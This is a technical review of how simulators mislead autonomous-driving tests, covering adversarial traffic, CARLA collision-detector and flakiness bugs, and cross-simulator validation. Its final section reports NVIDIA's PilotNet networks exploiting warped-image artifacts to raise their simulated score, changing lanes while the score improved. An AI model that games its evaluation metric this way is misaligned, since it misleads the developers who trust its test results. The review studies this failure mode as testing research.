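Corso and colleagues gave the search a bonus for each failure, based on how far its paths were from those of earlier failures. They tested this with two cars, one behind the other, approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. Any gap under half a meter counted as a failure. The search returned 25 failures both with and without the bonus.

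| What happened | Original reward | With bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| The lead car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian came too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car came too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk every time, and a pedestrian then walked up to it. With a bonus for failures that were different, the search found two other types, both of which might point to weaknesses in the driving software. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because the bonus doesn't depend on who caused the failure.

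To judge whether the car was to blame for a collision, the researchers used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules published in 2017. RSS computes the minimum safe distance between road users based on their speeds, the response time, and how hard each can accelerate and brake. When the actual distance is shorter, RSS specifies a proper response, such as braking at no less than a given rate. In the modified search, a collision counted only if the car's response had been improper for more than a set share of the run.

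Corso and colleagues tested this rule separately, on one car and one pedestrian, by sampling 1,000 runs from each trained tester. In most collisions found with the original reward, the car was not at fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into its side as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. They left combining the two rewards to future work.

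The RSS result depends on the values used in the rules. The researchers set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With their values, a car at 40 km/h needs a safe distance of 9 meters from a stationary obstacle. A response time of half a second would raise that to 15.5 meters, so a car still going 40 km/h at 12 meters from the obstacle would be classed as in danger instead of safe.

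### Traffic that drives into the ego vehicle

Simulated cars can cause the same problem as simulated pedestrians. In adversarial traffic, the search controls the movements of other road users to make the ego vehicle fail. If the search rewards a smaller gap between another car and the ego vehicle, the easiest way to increase the reward may be to drive that car straight at the ego vehicle.

The other car can also cut in too close. Suppose both cars are traveling at 50 km/h, and the other car moves into the lane 5 meters ahead and brakes as hard as the ego vehicle can. If the ego vehicle takes half a second to respond, it covers an extra 6.9 meters before it starts to slow down. That is more than the 5-meter gap, so it cannot avoid the crash by braking, however good its software is.

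Crashes of this kind can make up most of the results. According to *DynNPC* (2024), optimizing other vehicles to cause violations can make them overly aggressive, and in one set of violations diagnosed manually, other vehicles had caused them all. A search can also cause crashes by limiting the ego vehicle's options. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues made traffic reduce the ego vehicle's room to maneuver and block its view. They report about 32% more severe collisions than earlier methods. That figure alone doesn't show whether the driving systems were worse than previously thought, because a car with less room to maneuver also has fewer ways to avoid a crash.

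Traffic that ignores the ego vehicle produces unavoidable crashes even without an adversary. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, among randomly placed obstacles that moved at constant speed and ignored traffic rules. In 240 hours, they recorded 1,109 collisions and judged that Apollo was responsible for none of them. In 1,097 of the collisions, an obstacle hit Apollo's car from behind while the car was waiting at a stop line or driving normally.

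### Deciding which crashes count

One remedy is to keep the simulated traffic close to recorded driving. STRIVE, an earlier method, searches only among movements that a model trained on real traffic can produce. This makes unrealistic swerves less likely, but a plausible movement can still leave the ego vehicle unable to avoid a crash. A model of ordinary traffic also assigns low probability to drunk or wrong-way driving, so a search that stays close to it may never test those hazards.

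Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, check realism in a similar way. They trained an adversarial car to make the vehicles behind it violate their safe distance while it kept its own, which rules out simple ramming. They then measured how much its behavior differed from that of a non-adversarial driver. On a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning produced about 155 failures per 1,000 samples, against 118 for an older search method. The learned behavior also scored as more realistic, but only by about half the standard deviation across four repetitions. They don't report checking whether the following cars could have avoided the crashes.

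*Natural Adversaries*, another 2026 project, uses explicit rules instead of a learned model. Its search moves ordinary roadside objects to confuse Apollo's perception, but only into positions that street-design guidelines allow. *Natural Adversaries* reports that this led Apollo to violate 15 of 24 traffic laws. The rules make the street layout realistic, but they don't show that Apollo would make the same mistakes if it saw the same objects through a real camera.

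A developer can test directly whether a crash was avoidable by searching for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. STRIVE does this after finding a crash and keeps the scenario only if such a path exists. But an optimizer with access to the whole run can move the ego vehicle out of the way before the other car has done anything unusual. A real driving system lacks this advance information, so it might not have been able to avoid the crash.

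In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the hindsight by fixing the order of events. Their method first plans the attack against an ego vehicle that doesn't react. The ego vehicle must then keep to its original course until shortly after the attack becomes observable, when it may respond. In one example, a car cut in and slowed down, and the ego vehicle avoided it by braking at a moderate 2.8 m/s².

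When Zeng and colleagues let each car's goals influence both cars, the ego vehicle's goal of staying safe also pushed the attacker away and canceled the attack. When they planned the attack against an ego vehicle that was already responding, the attacker followed the ego vehicle's response and braked to a standstill. When scenarios were judged independently of the specification, the full method's rate of valid scenarios was 0.14 higher than that of a conventional method tuned for each scenario type. The full method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situations that their public data could represent.

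These checks rely on the simulator's physics. Zeng and colleagues use a simple motion model with limits on acceleration and turning. If the braking limit is too high for a wet road, the check will label some unavoidable crashes as avoidable.

A check that starts when the danger appears can also discard crashes that better driving would have prevented. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 12 meters ahead of the ego vehicle. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 19 meters to stop, so the check would classify the crash as unavoidable and discard it. At 30 km/h the car would need only 8.5 meters, and a careful driver might have slowed down before passing the van. The defect is the speed the driving system chose before the check begins.

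Fault rules judge a crash by what a reasonable driver would have done. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the driving system with a reference driver model. A crash that the reference driver avoids counts as a failure of the driving system, and a crash that it also suffers is weak evidence of one. The comparison is part of the adversary's reward, so the search favors crashes attributable to the driving system from the start. But different reference models attribute different crashes to the system, so the number of failures depends partly on which model the developer chooses. And if the reference is a careful human, the method gives less weight to crashes that such a human couldn't avoid but a car with sensors on every side could.

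Testing whether a car is to blame for a crash is also narrower than testing whether it drives safely. Huai and colleagues note that in California the car in front is almost never at fault in a rear-end collision. That seems fair when the front car is waiting at a stop line, but an automated car can also cause a rear-end collision by braking hard for a shadow. A rule that always blames the driver behind would hide that defect.

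### When every car runs the same software

Huai and colleagues avoid most of these judgments by having Apollo drive every car in the scenario, a method they call Doppelgänger testing. They reason that if two cars collide while the same software is driving both, that software must have made a mistake.

A genetic algorithm chose the routes, starting times, pedestrians and traffic signals. It favored scenarios in which cars came close to other road users, had conflicting paths, made many different decisions and broke more rules. In 240 hours, the search produced 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers checked each by hand and found that 123 revealed a bug in Apollo, which they sorted into eight types. Of those 123 scenarios, 83 were collisions, and in another 33 Apollo rolled past a stop sign without fully stopping. In the remaining 42 of the 165, a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving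 car that had the right of way. The pedestrians followed fixed paths and ignored everyone else, so the test still produced crashes that weren't Apollo's fault.

In one of the most complicated crashes, a car moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped car, then halted on the center line to let an oncoming car through. The oncoming car treated it as an obstacle and tried to go around it, but also got stuck because the stopped car had started moving. The first car then returned to its own lane and hit the car it had been passing. Traffic that replayed fixed movements could not have produced this chain of reactions. *Drivora* (2026) has since made it possible to run the same driving system in several cars within a more general testing tool, but so far it reports only demonstration results.

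The reasoning behind Doppelgänger testing has gaps. The test gave each copy of Apollo the exact positions of the other cars, so it couldn't reveal missed detections. A collision between two copies could also be an artifact of the simulator moving the cars incorrectly. And because every car drove the way Apollo does, none behaved like a human driver who speeds or runs stop signs.

Such a driver did appear in the random tests that Huai and colleagues used for comparison. Apollo's car stopped at a stop sign, saw a clear intersection and pulled out. Another car then ran its own stop sign at 10 m/s without slowing. Apollo predicted that it would go straight, but it turned right and the two collided. The researchers dismissed the crash as entirely the other car's fault and pointed out that it had turned at an unrealistic speed. Turning at that speed on a curve with a 10-meter radius does require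 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is more than ordinary tires can usually provide. But real drivers do run stop signs, and whether Apollo can cope with one who then turns at a realistic speed remains untested.

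## Which simulator faults have been mistaken for driving failures, or have hidden them?

Driving simulators have ordinary software bugs. Some of these bugs make a safe driving system crash, and others let a crash go unrecorded.

In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (2022), Kim, Jeon and colleagues tested two driving systems in CARLA: Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler system that comes with the simulator. Their search tool, DriveFuzz, adds cars, pedestrians and slippery patches to a scenario one at a time and varies them. It then builds on the version in which the ego vehicle drives worst, judged by hard braking, skidding and near misses. In a week of running, it found 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA itself.

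All three CARLA bugs first looked like driving failures. To find the cause of a failure, the researchers replayed the recorded messages between the simulator and the driving software. They checked whether the sensors had read the scene accurately, the perception software had interpreted the data correctly, the planner had found a feasible path, and the controller had issued suitable commands. If all four work correctly and the car still crashes, the fault is most likely in the simulator.

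### Controls, maps and traffic

In one run, Autoware began a left turn at an intersection, but the car didn't turn sharply enough and drove into a building. The recorded commands showed that Autoware kept steering further left as the car went off course. CARLA had not applied the commands properly, so the failure was spurious. Kim and colleagues point out that a mechanical fault could have the same effect in a real car. But this run was supposed to test an ordinary left turn, and a test of how Autoware copes with broken steering should be labeled that way.

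The second bug was in a CARLA map, which listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane. The planner sent the car down it, and the car got stuck behind the tanks. Real maps go out of date too, so a driving system that can't get out of a blocked lane may also have a defect worth fixing. The third bug was that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results.

Three bugs out of 34 is 9% of the causes found, but the share of simulated failures that are spurious could be higher or lower, because one cause can produce any number of failures. The researchers had also not yet reproduced the other bugs on a real vehicle, so some of those may depend on the simulator too. For example, Autoware stopped permanently at the bottom of a steep hill because it mistook the road ahead for an obstacle. Autoware's developers confirmed the bug, but it occurs only where a slope of more than 30 degrees flattens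 out abruptly. The steepest street in the world, in Dunedin, New Zealand, has a slope of about 19 degrees.

Faults in the scene can also make a test too easy. CARLA sometimes fails to place all the pedestrians and vehicles that a tester asks for, and it doesn't record how many it placed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). A tester who asks for 50 pedestrians might get 30 and record a pass on an easier test than intended.

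### Rendering

There is little evidence that rendering bugs are a common cause of false failures, even though simulated images often look wrong. None of the three CARLA bugs was a rendering fault, and it is hard to find well-documented cases in which a specific rendering bug made perception software fail and the car crash.

One possible reason is that such bugs are hard to recognize. An engineer can compare a steering command with the car's path and see that they don't match. But suppose the perception software misses a pedestrian because the simulator has drawn a shadow too dark. The recording then contains a plausible image and a missed detection, and the engineer will probably blame the perception software. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that rendering bugs are harmless. (A neural network trained on simulated images can also learn to rely on their oddities,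 which doesn't require a bug at all.)

### Collisions that CARLA ignored

Many tests rely on the simulator's own collision detector. Kim and colleagues checked CARLA's by having a fast car drive straight into the back of the ego vehicle at 100 locations, and the detector reported every collision. Using their tool ICSFuzz, Fu and colleagues found that other kinds of collision were much harder to detect.

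ICSFuzz starts from a scenario in which the ego vehicle hits something and CARLA reports it. It then changes the collision in small steps by varying the ego vehicle's speed, its direction, and how far it is from the other road user when it changes course. After each run, ICSFuzz checks whether the three-dimensional boxes around the two objects overlapped. If they did and CARLA reported nothing, ICSFuzz counts the run as an ignored collision.

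In 36 hours, ICSFuzz found 473 ignored collisions of ten types in CARLA 0.9.13. Fu and colleagues gave the same overlap check to DriveFuzz, which starts from safe scenarios, and it found 12 collisions of three types in the same time. Many of the collisions were slight grazes, but in some the car knocked over a pedestrian or a cyclist, and in one type it hit a bicycle from behind and sent it flying.

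How often CARLA's collision detector missed a collision depended heavily on the angle. When the car drove straight ahead into a pedestrian crossing the road, the detector missed about 3% of collisions. At the widest angles tested, it missed 27% on one side and 40% on the other. With a pedestrian standing at the roadside, it missed 1.5% of collisions if the car changed course 2 to 3 meters away, and 58% if the car did so 6 to 7 meters away. For crossing pedestrians, however, the share fell with distance. Speed had less effect. ICSFuzz works without access to the simulator's code, so these results don't explain why the detector fails.

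ICSFuzz looks for collisions that CARLA will ignore, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary testing misses collisions. The overlap check can also report a false collision, because the box around a cyclist includes some empty space that a car can enter without touching the bicycle. Still, CARLA's developers confirmed all the ignored collisions as bugs and soon fixed some of them.

When CARLA's collision detector misses a collision, the test records a pass instead of a failure. This probably affects good driving systems more than bad ones, because a system that slightly misjudges a gap is more likely to clip a cyclist than to hit one squarely, and the detector is often worse at detecting glancing contact. A failure search that relies on the detector will also classify the scenario as safe and may move on to another, although a search guided by the distance between the two vehicles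 could still find the collision.

CARLA's other checks have similar gaps. When Kim and colleagues forced the car to steer left out of its lane in 100 scenarios, the lane sensor missed the departure in four because of a known fault. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, describe a scenario in which the car drove straight through a street barrier in all ten runs. CARLA reported between zero and five collisions per run, although the car behaved the same way each time. The researchers suspect a bug that lets the sensor report several collisions in a single frame. When CARLA reports none, the car passes the collision check despite driving through a barrier that would have damaged or stopped a real car.

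### The same test with different results

Software testers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail without any change to the test or the software under test. Simulators should be able to avoid flakiness, since a program given the same inputs can repeat the same calculations. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of 128 CARLA scenarios ten times with the same neural network driving the car, and the results varied in 40 of the scenarios, or 31%.

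In one of these scenarios, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it got through safely, ended up in a standoff with the red car, hit it, or hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that tiny differences in the cars' positions led to different decisions. Such differences can arise when a simulator runs calculations in parallel and they finish in a different order, or when it schedules events by the computer's clock instead of simulated time.

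In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 96 of 220 shorter scenarios (44%) were flaky in a newer version of CARLA. Comparing the sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs revealed differences in all 220 scenarios. In 217, the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that most of the variation comes from how CARLA sets up the scene. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, so a more detailed simulator can be much less repeatable.

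*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied several test setups in two open-source simulators. According to a summary in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), 4% to 68% of the tests were flaky by one of the study's two definitions, and up to 74% were flaky in some setups by the other.

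For these figures, Osikowicz and colleagues called a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any safety rule changed between runs. A scenario with one collision in the first run and two in the second counted as flaky, although the car failed both times. The share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may therefore be well below 31% or 44%. Ten runs can also miss rare variation. For example, if a scenario turns out differently one time in 20, ten runs have only a 40% chance of showing it.

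The MetaDrive scenarios also had no pedestrians or cyclists, and a different neural network drove the car, so Osikowicz and colleagues warn against comparing MetaDrive and CARLA directly. In both CARLA studies, collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. There is no single figure for how flaky simulated driving tests are in general, but the CARLA results are a reason to distrust any collision a tester has seen only once.

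### Keeping the worst of several runs

Averaging repeated runs of a test makes its result more reliable, but a failure search may instead keep the worst run, which makes false failures more common. Suppose the search tries 1,000 scenarios that the driving system handles safely, and a simulator glitch causes a crash in 1% of runs. With one run per scenario, the search reports about 10 false crashes. With ten runs per scenario, the chance of at least one glitch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so keeping the worst run produces about 96 false crashes. If the search then creates new scenarios by varying the ones that crashed, as a genetic algorithm does, it will spend much of its remaining time on variations of scenarios that the driving system handles safely.

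Keeping the worst run is still useful for finding real defects that only sometimes cause a crash. If a defect causes a crash in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten runs have a 65% chance. The tester can then run the scenario again and use only the new runs to estimate how often it fails. The time required is a serious obstacle, though. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each, so ten runs of 1,000 such scenarios would take 90 days on one machine.

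A crash that happens in only some runs may still be a real driving failure. Real cars never arrive at a four-way stop in exactly the same position twice, so a driving system that crashes after a shift of a few centimeters may well have a dangerous defect. But the varying collision counts at the street barrier aren't evidence about the driving system, because the car did the same thing every time. Engineers have to compare the recordings to find out whether the car's behavior changed or only the simulator's report of it. Even when the behavior did change, the proportion of simulated runs that end in a crash is not an estimate of how often the crash would happen on the road. The variation in CARLA comes from how the simulator happens to be programmed, and nobody has matched it to the variation in real traffic.

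## How many failures found in one simulator hold up in another?

A developer who suspects that a simulated crash is spurious can run the same scenario in a second simulator with different physics and sensor models. If the crash depends on a quirk of the first simulator, it will probably not happen in the second.

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver. In each scenario, a car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It ran 40 times in each simulator and returned 400 scenarios from each. A scenario counted as a failure if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had not detected them.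 The researchers then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other.

Two standard measures describe the results. Precision is the share of failures reported by the first simulator that also occur in the second test. Recall is the share of all failures in the second test that the first simulator reported.

| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
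| Failed in both | 78 | 212 |
| Failed only in the first simulator | 151 | 24 |
| Failed only in the second simulator | 38 | 0 |
| Passed in both | 133 | 164 |
| Precision | 78 of 229 (34%) | 212 of 236 (90%) |
| Recall | 78 of 116 (67%) | 212 of 212 (100%) |

The two simulators agreed on 94% of the scenarios from the Pro-SiVIC searches, but on only 53% of those from the PreScan searches. The rate of agreement between two simulators therefore depends on which scenarios the developer runs. The recall figures are also too high, because they cover only scenarios that the first search returned. The PreScan searches returned no scenarios with the car travelling below 36 km/h, so a failure at 30 km/h that occurs only in Pro-SiVIC could not lower PreScan's recall.

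In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that Pro-SiVIC did not confirm, the car and the pedestrian did not come close to each other in Pro-SiVIC. The system under test only warns the driver and never brakes or steers, so the simulators must have moved the car or the pedestrian differently. In the other 45, the two still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. This happened even though the researchers had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible.

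The two sets of failures also suggested different defects. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 failures occurred when the car was going faster than about 68 km/h, so an engineer would look for a problem with speed. In Pro-SiVIC, most failures had the pedestrian's walking direction in common. The only pattern that held in both simulators was that every scenario the searches returned at 72 km/h or more was a failure.

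### Requiring simulators to agree

One response is to report a failure only when two simulators agree on it. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call simulators used this way digital siblings. They tested lane-keeping neural networks in BeamNG, which models the car as masses joined by springs, and Udacity, which models it as a rigid body.

The method searches each simulator separately for roads on which the car leaves its lane, then tests the roads found in each simulator in the other. It groups the roads by their number of bends and the sharpness of the sharpest bend. For each group, it multiplies the failure rate in one simulator by the failure rate in the other. One group of roads with three bends caused failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG, so its product was zero and the method predicted no failures. The product is a cautious score rather than an estimate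 of how often the car will fail, since a group on which the car fails half the time in both simulators scores only 25%.

The researchers checked the predictions in a third simulator, which closely models a real 1:16 scale car. The group with three bends caused no failures there either. The combined score predicted failures better than either sibling alone in four of six cases (three networks, each trained in two ways), though the improvement over the better sibling was usually small. In one case the combination scored 0.68 on a measure that summarizes precision and recall, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.51 for Udacity. Combining the two mainly protects a developer who doesn't know which simulator is worse. The results are for a very small car, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that even physical tests on scaled vehicles do not by themselves show what a full-size one would do.

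Digital siblings can waste much of their testing time, because each search may keep refining failures that the other simulator will reject. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead run every road in both simulators during a single search. Their method, MultiSim, describes a road by the angles and lengths of its segments and gives the search four goals:

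- make the car stray far from the center of its lane in the first simulator
- make it stray far in the second
- keep the difference between those two distances small
- keep the road different from those already tried

A genetic algorithm favors a road if no other road does at least as well on every goal. It creates new roads by swapping the ends of two existing ones or by changing a segment's angle or length. MultiSim reports a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 meters from the center of its lane in both simulators.

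The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2 and ViT, which steer from camera images alone, and TCP, which also uses a planned path. They searched for failures using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, always leaving out at least one. They then took up to three failing roads from each group of similar roads and ran each road five times in every simulator left out of the search. They called a failure "valid" only if the car failed every time.

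On average, 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 70% for MultiSim. But to count as valid, a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more simulators, while one from digital siblings or MultiSim had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. If each failure had an independent 69% chance of recurring in each additional simulator, 69% of the failures already found in two simulators would be valid, but only about 48% (0.69 × 0.69) of those found in one. Discarding failures that don't recur in a second simulator could therefore produce averages close to the reported ones, even if the joint search were no better at finding failures.

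It is fairer to compare how many valid failures each method finds in the same time, and those results are mixed. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators. Searching in either BeamNG or Udacity alone found significantly more than MultiSim did using both. For TCP, pairs that included Udacity found more than the single simulators. MultiSim's clearest advantage is that it leaves engineers fewer invalid failures to examine.

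The averages also combine very different results from different simulator pairs. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of MultiSim's failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. A developer can't tell in advance which pair will suit a new system.

The 99% figure may also be less impressive than it looks. Those failures were confirmed in Udacity, and Sorokin and colleagues noticed that Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators. Such a car will leave its lane on many difficult roads whatever the driving system does, so its failures are weak confirmation. But the limited steering can't fully explain the 99%, because only a quarter of TCP's failures from the same pair were confirmed in Udacity.

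Some disagreements seem to come from the way the tests were set up. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane after a sharp curve near the end of the road, which it did not do in the other two simulators. The researchers suspect that it was reacting to seeing the road end. The test roads stop abruptly in a field of grass, so this behavior may never matter on a real street.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict disagreements between simulators and had MultiSim skip roads where a disagreement was likely. For TCP with BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44%. In the DAVE-2 run they examined, the predicted disagreements lay between the groups of roads where the car passed and the groups where it failed. This makes sense because on a road that the car can only just manage, a slight difference in steering changes whether it passes or fails.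 But skipping these roads also misses any real failures among them.

### Choosing a simulator for each test

SimFusion also predicts disagreements, but it uses the predictions to decide which scenarios need a slower, more realistic test. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator to train the classifier. The scenarios covered two driving systems: Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a motion planner that runs on a research van in Munich. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

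Most of that agreement was on scenarios that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten, failed in both. According to a footnote, 6.5% of Autoware Mini's failures in the low-fidelity simulator also occurred in the high-fidelity one (precision), and 11.3% of its high-fidelity failures also occurred in the low-fidelity simulator (recall). For FrenetiX, precision was 9.3% and recall was 25.4%.

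The footnote conflicts with the main text in two ways. Its rates for Autoware Mini imply agreement of 62.2%, and those for FrenetiX imply 78.4%, so the names of the two systems appear to be swapped. The rates also imply that low-fidelity failures that did not recur in high fidelity were more common than high-fidelity failures that the low-fidelity simulator missed, but the main text describes the opposite. If the main text is right about this, the values for precision and recall should be swapped. Either way, precision was at most 25.4%, so at least about three-quarters of the low-fidelity failures did not recur in high fidelity.

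Agreement of 78.5% can therefore give a false impression of reliability. A simulator that passed every scenario would have agreed with the high-fidelity one even more often, though it would have found no failures. This happens whenever precision is below 50%, because false alarms then outnumber confirmed failures, and changing every reported failure to a pass corrects more results than it spoils.

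During a search, SimFusion's classifier estimates the probability that the two simulators will agree on each new scenario. Scenarios with an estimate above 0.8 run in the low-fidelity simulator, and the rest run in the high-fidelity one. The researchers reran all low-fidelity failures in the high-fidelity simulator to see whether they recurred. In the same search time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as high-fidelity testing alone, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs.

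Testing only in low fidelity did far worse. In the scenario where another car cuts in front of Autoware Mini, low-fidelity searches averaged 612 tests, but none of the failures they found were confirmed in the high-fidelity simulator. High-fidelity searches averaged 320 tests and found about 129 failures.

The classifier's predictions seem to account for less of SimFusion's advantage than the researchers suggest. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than choosing the simulator for each scenario at random did. For FrenetiX, SimFusion averaged 44 confirmed failures per search, compared with 16 for high-fidelity testing alone. The 22% difference implies that random choice averaged about 36, so most of the gain came from mixing the two simulators.

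Low-fidelity passes are also unreliable, even when the classifier predicts that the high-fidelity result will agree. When the researchers reran a sample of these passes in high fidelity, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed.

### Comparing a simulator with a real car

All these studies use another simulator to confirm failures, but the track tests by Fremont and colleagues allow the same calculation with a real car. Five of the eight track runs of simulated failures violated the distance rule, so precision was 62.5%. Those five were among six violations on the track, so recall was 83%. The precision figure is uncertain because the researchers could stage only some of the simulated failures. Their equipment could not easily reproduce those in which the pedestrian started late. The recall figure is even less certain, because simulated failures made up a far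 larger share of the track runs than of the 1,294 simulated scenarios, 98% of which passed. One of the 15 track runs of simulated passes violated the rule. If the same share of all simulated passes did so, there would be about 85 missed failures and only about 16 confirmed ones, and recall would be 16%. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers chose some passing cases that were close to failing, and the missed failure was one of those.

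### Shared errors and missing causes

Agreement between simulators is good evidence only if they are unlikely to have the same errors. If both use log replay for traffic, a replayed car that runs into the braking ego vehicle in one will do so in the other, and the second simulator will reproduce a spurious failure. Shared errors can also hide failures. If both simulators model braking on a wet street as if it were dry, a car that brakes too late will pass in both, and engineers who rerun only failures won't recheck that test.

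Simulators that share software can share errors. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Agreement between those two is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between either one and BeamNG, which calculates the car's motion differently.

A second simulator can confirm a high proportion of failures because it shares the first simulator's errors. Suppose the first simulator reports 100 failures, 30 real and 70 spurious, and the second reproduces 24 of the real ones. The table compares a second simulator whose errors are mostly different with one that shares half of the first simulator's errors.

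| | Mostly different errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures confirmed | 24 | 24 |
| Spurious failures confirmed | 4 | 35 |
| All failures confirmed | 28 | 59 |
| Share of confirmed failures that are real | 86% | 41% |

The simulator with shared errors confirms more than twice as many failures as the other, but most of the failures it confirms are spurious. The developer sees only the third row, so that simulator looks like the better match.

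In both columns, the developer also discards six real failures because they did not recur. This can happen when only one of the simulators models the cause. For example, if one simulator supplies exact positions, requiring both to fail would remove every crash that depends on a missed detection. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behavior are expensive or difficult to simulate well. A failure caused by one of these may occur only in the simulator that models it.

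Borg and colleagues recommend relying mainly on failures that occur in more than one simulator. But they also describe PreScan as concentrating on physics and mechanics and Pro-SiVIC as specializing in accurate sensor models, so it matters why a failure occurs in only one of them. In the 45 cases where the system missed the pedestrian in PreScan but detected them in Pro-SiVIC, there is reason to suspect the failure was spurious, because Pro-SiVIC has the better sensor models. In the 106 cases where the car and the pedestrian came close in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC, the difference was in motion, which is PreScan's specialty, so some of those failures may be real.

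## How do learned policies steer by image artifacts?

A policy that drives from camera images can learn to use anything in them that raises its score, including distortions the simulator added. The best-documented cases involve simulators that alter recorded video to create a closed-loop test. NVIDIA and comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software, each found that their neural networks had learned to steer by the resulting distortion.

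### Why distortion shows where the car is

A recording shows the road only from where the camera was. If the simulated car drifts half a meter to the right of the human driver's path, the simulator has to produce a view that no camera recorded. The simplest way is to warp the nearest recorded frame. Developers also train on warped frames, because a network trained only on well-centered driving doesn't learn to return to the middle of the lane. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, learned from altered images for this reason.

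Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, describe a warp that treats the world as flat. On flat ground, a point's height in the image determines its distance from the camera. The warp leaves everything above the horizon alone and slides each row of pixels below it sideways. For a level camera, the geometry gives the amount:

sideways shift = (displacement of the car ÷ height of the camera) × distance of the row below the horizon

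This is correct for lane markings but wrong for anything that rises above the road. All points on a utility pole are about equally far from the camera, so in a real view from the new position they would all move sideways together. In the warped image, the base of the pole moves by the right amount, higher points move less, and the part above the horizon doesn't move at all, so the part below the horizon leans. If the camera is 1.5 meters above the road and the car is half a meter off the recorded path, this lean is about 18 degrees for every upright pole, whatever its distance. At a quarter of a meter, the lean is about 9 degrees, and on the recorded path it is zero.

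The lean therefore shows how far the car is from the recorded path, and on which side. If training also treats the human driver's path as correct, a network can find that path by steering toward the position where the poles stand upright, without using the lane markings.

### The lane-keeping networks that changed lanes

PilotNet was an NVIDIA research system that used one neural network to turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. The team tested new versions in a closed-loop simulator that warped recorded video. A run failed whenever a wheel of the simulated car touched a lane boundary that people had marked in the recordings. The main score was the average distance between failures. At first this score tracked performance on the road, so the team treated it as reliable.

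In mid-2019, the driving became less stable on the road while the simulated distance between failures kept rising. The team had added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how it sampled the data.

Some recordings in which the human driver changed lanes were included in the simulated tests by mistake, and networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes. This suggested that the networks were steering by image artifacts. Nothing on the road called for a lane change, but the images were least distorted along the human driver's path, so a network that steered toward undistorted images followed the driver into the next lane.

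Bojarski and colleagues concluded that their own tuning had caused the problem. They had kept the changes that raised the simulated score. They compare this to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains a network's weights, but with engineers choosing the steps. As with the best of 1,000 simulated policies, the top versions scored highest partly because they gained most from the simulator's errors.

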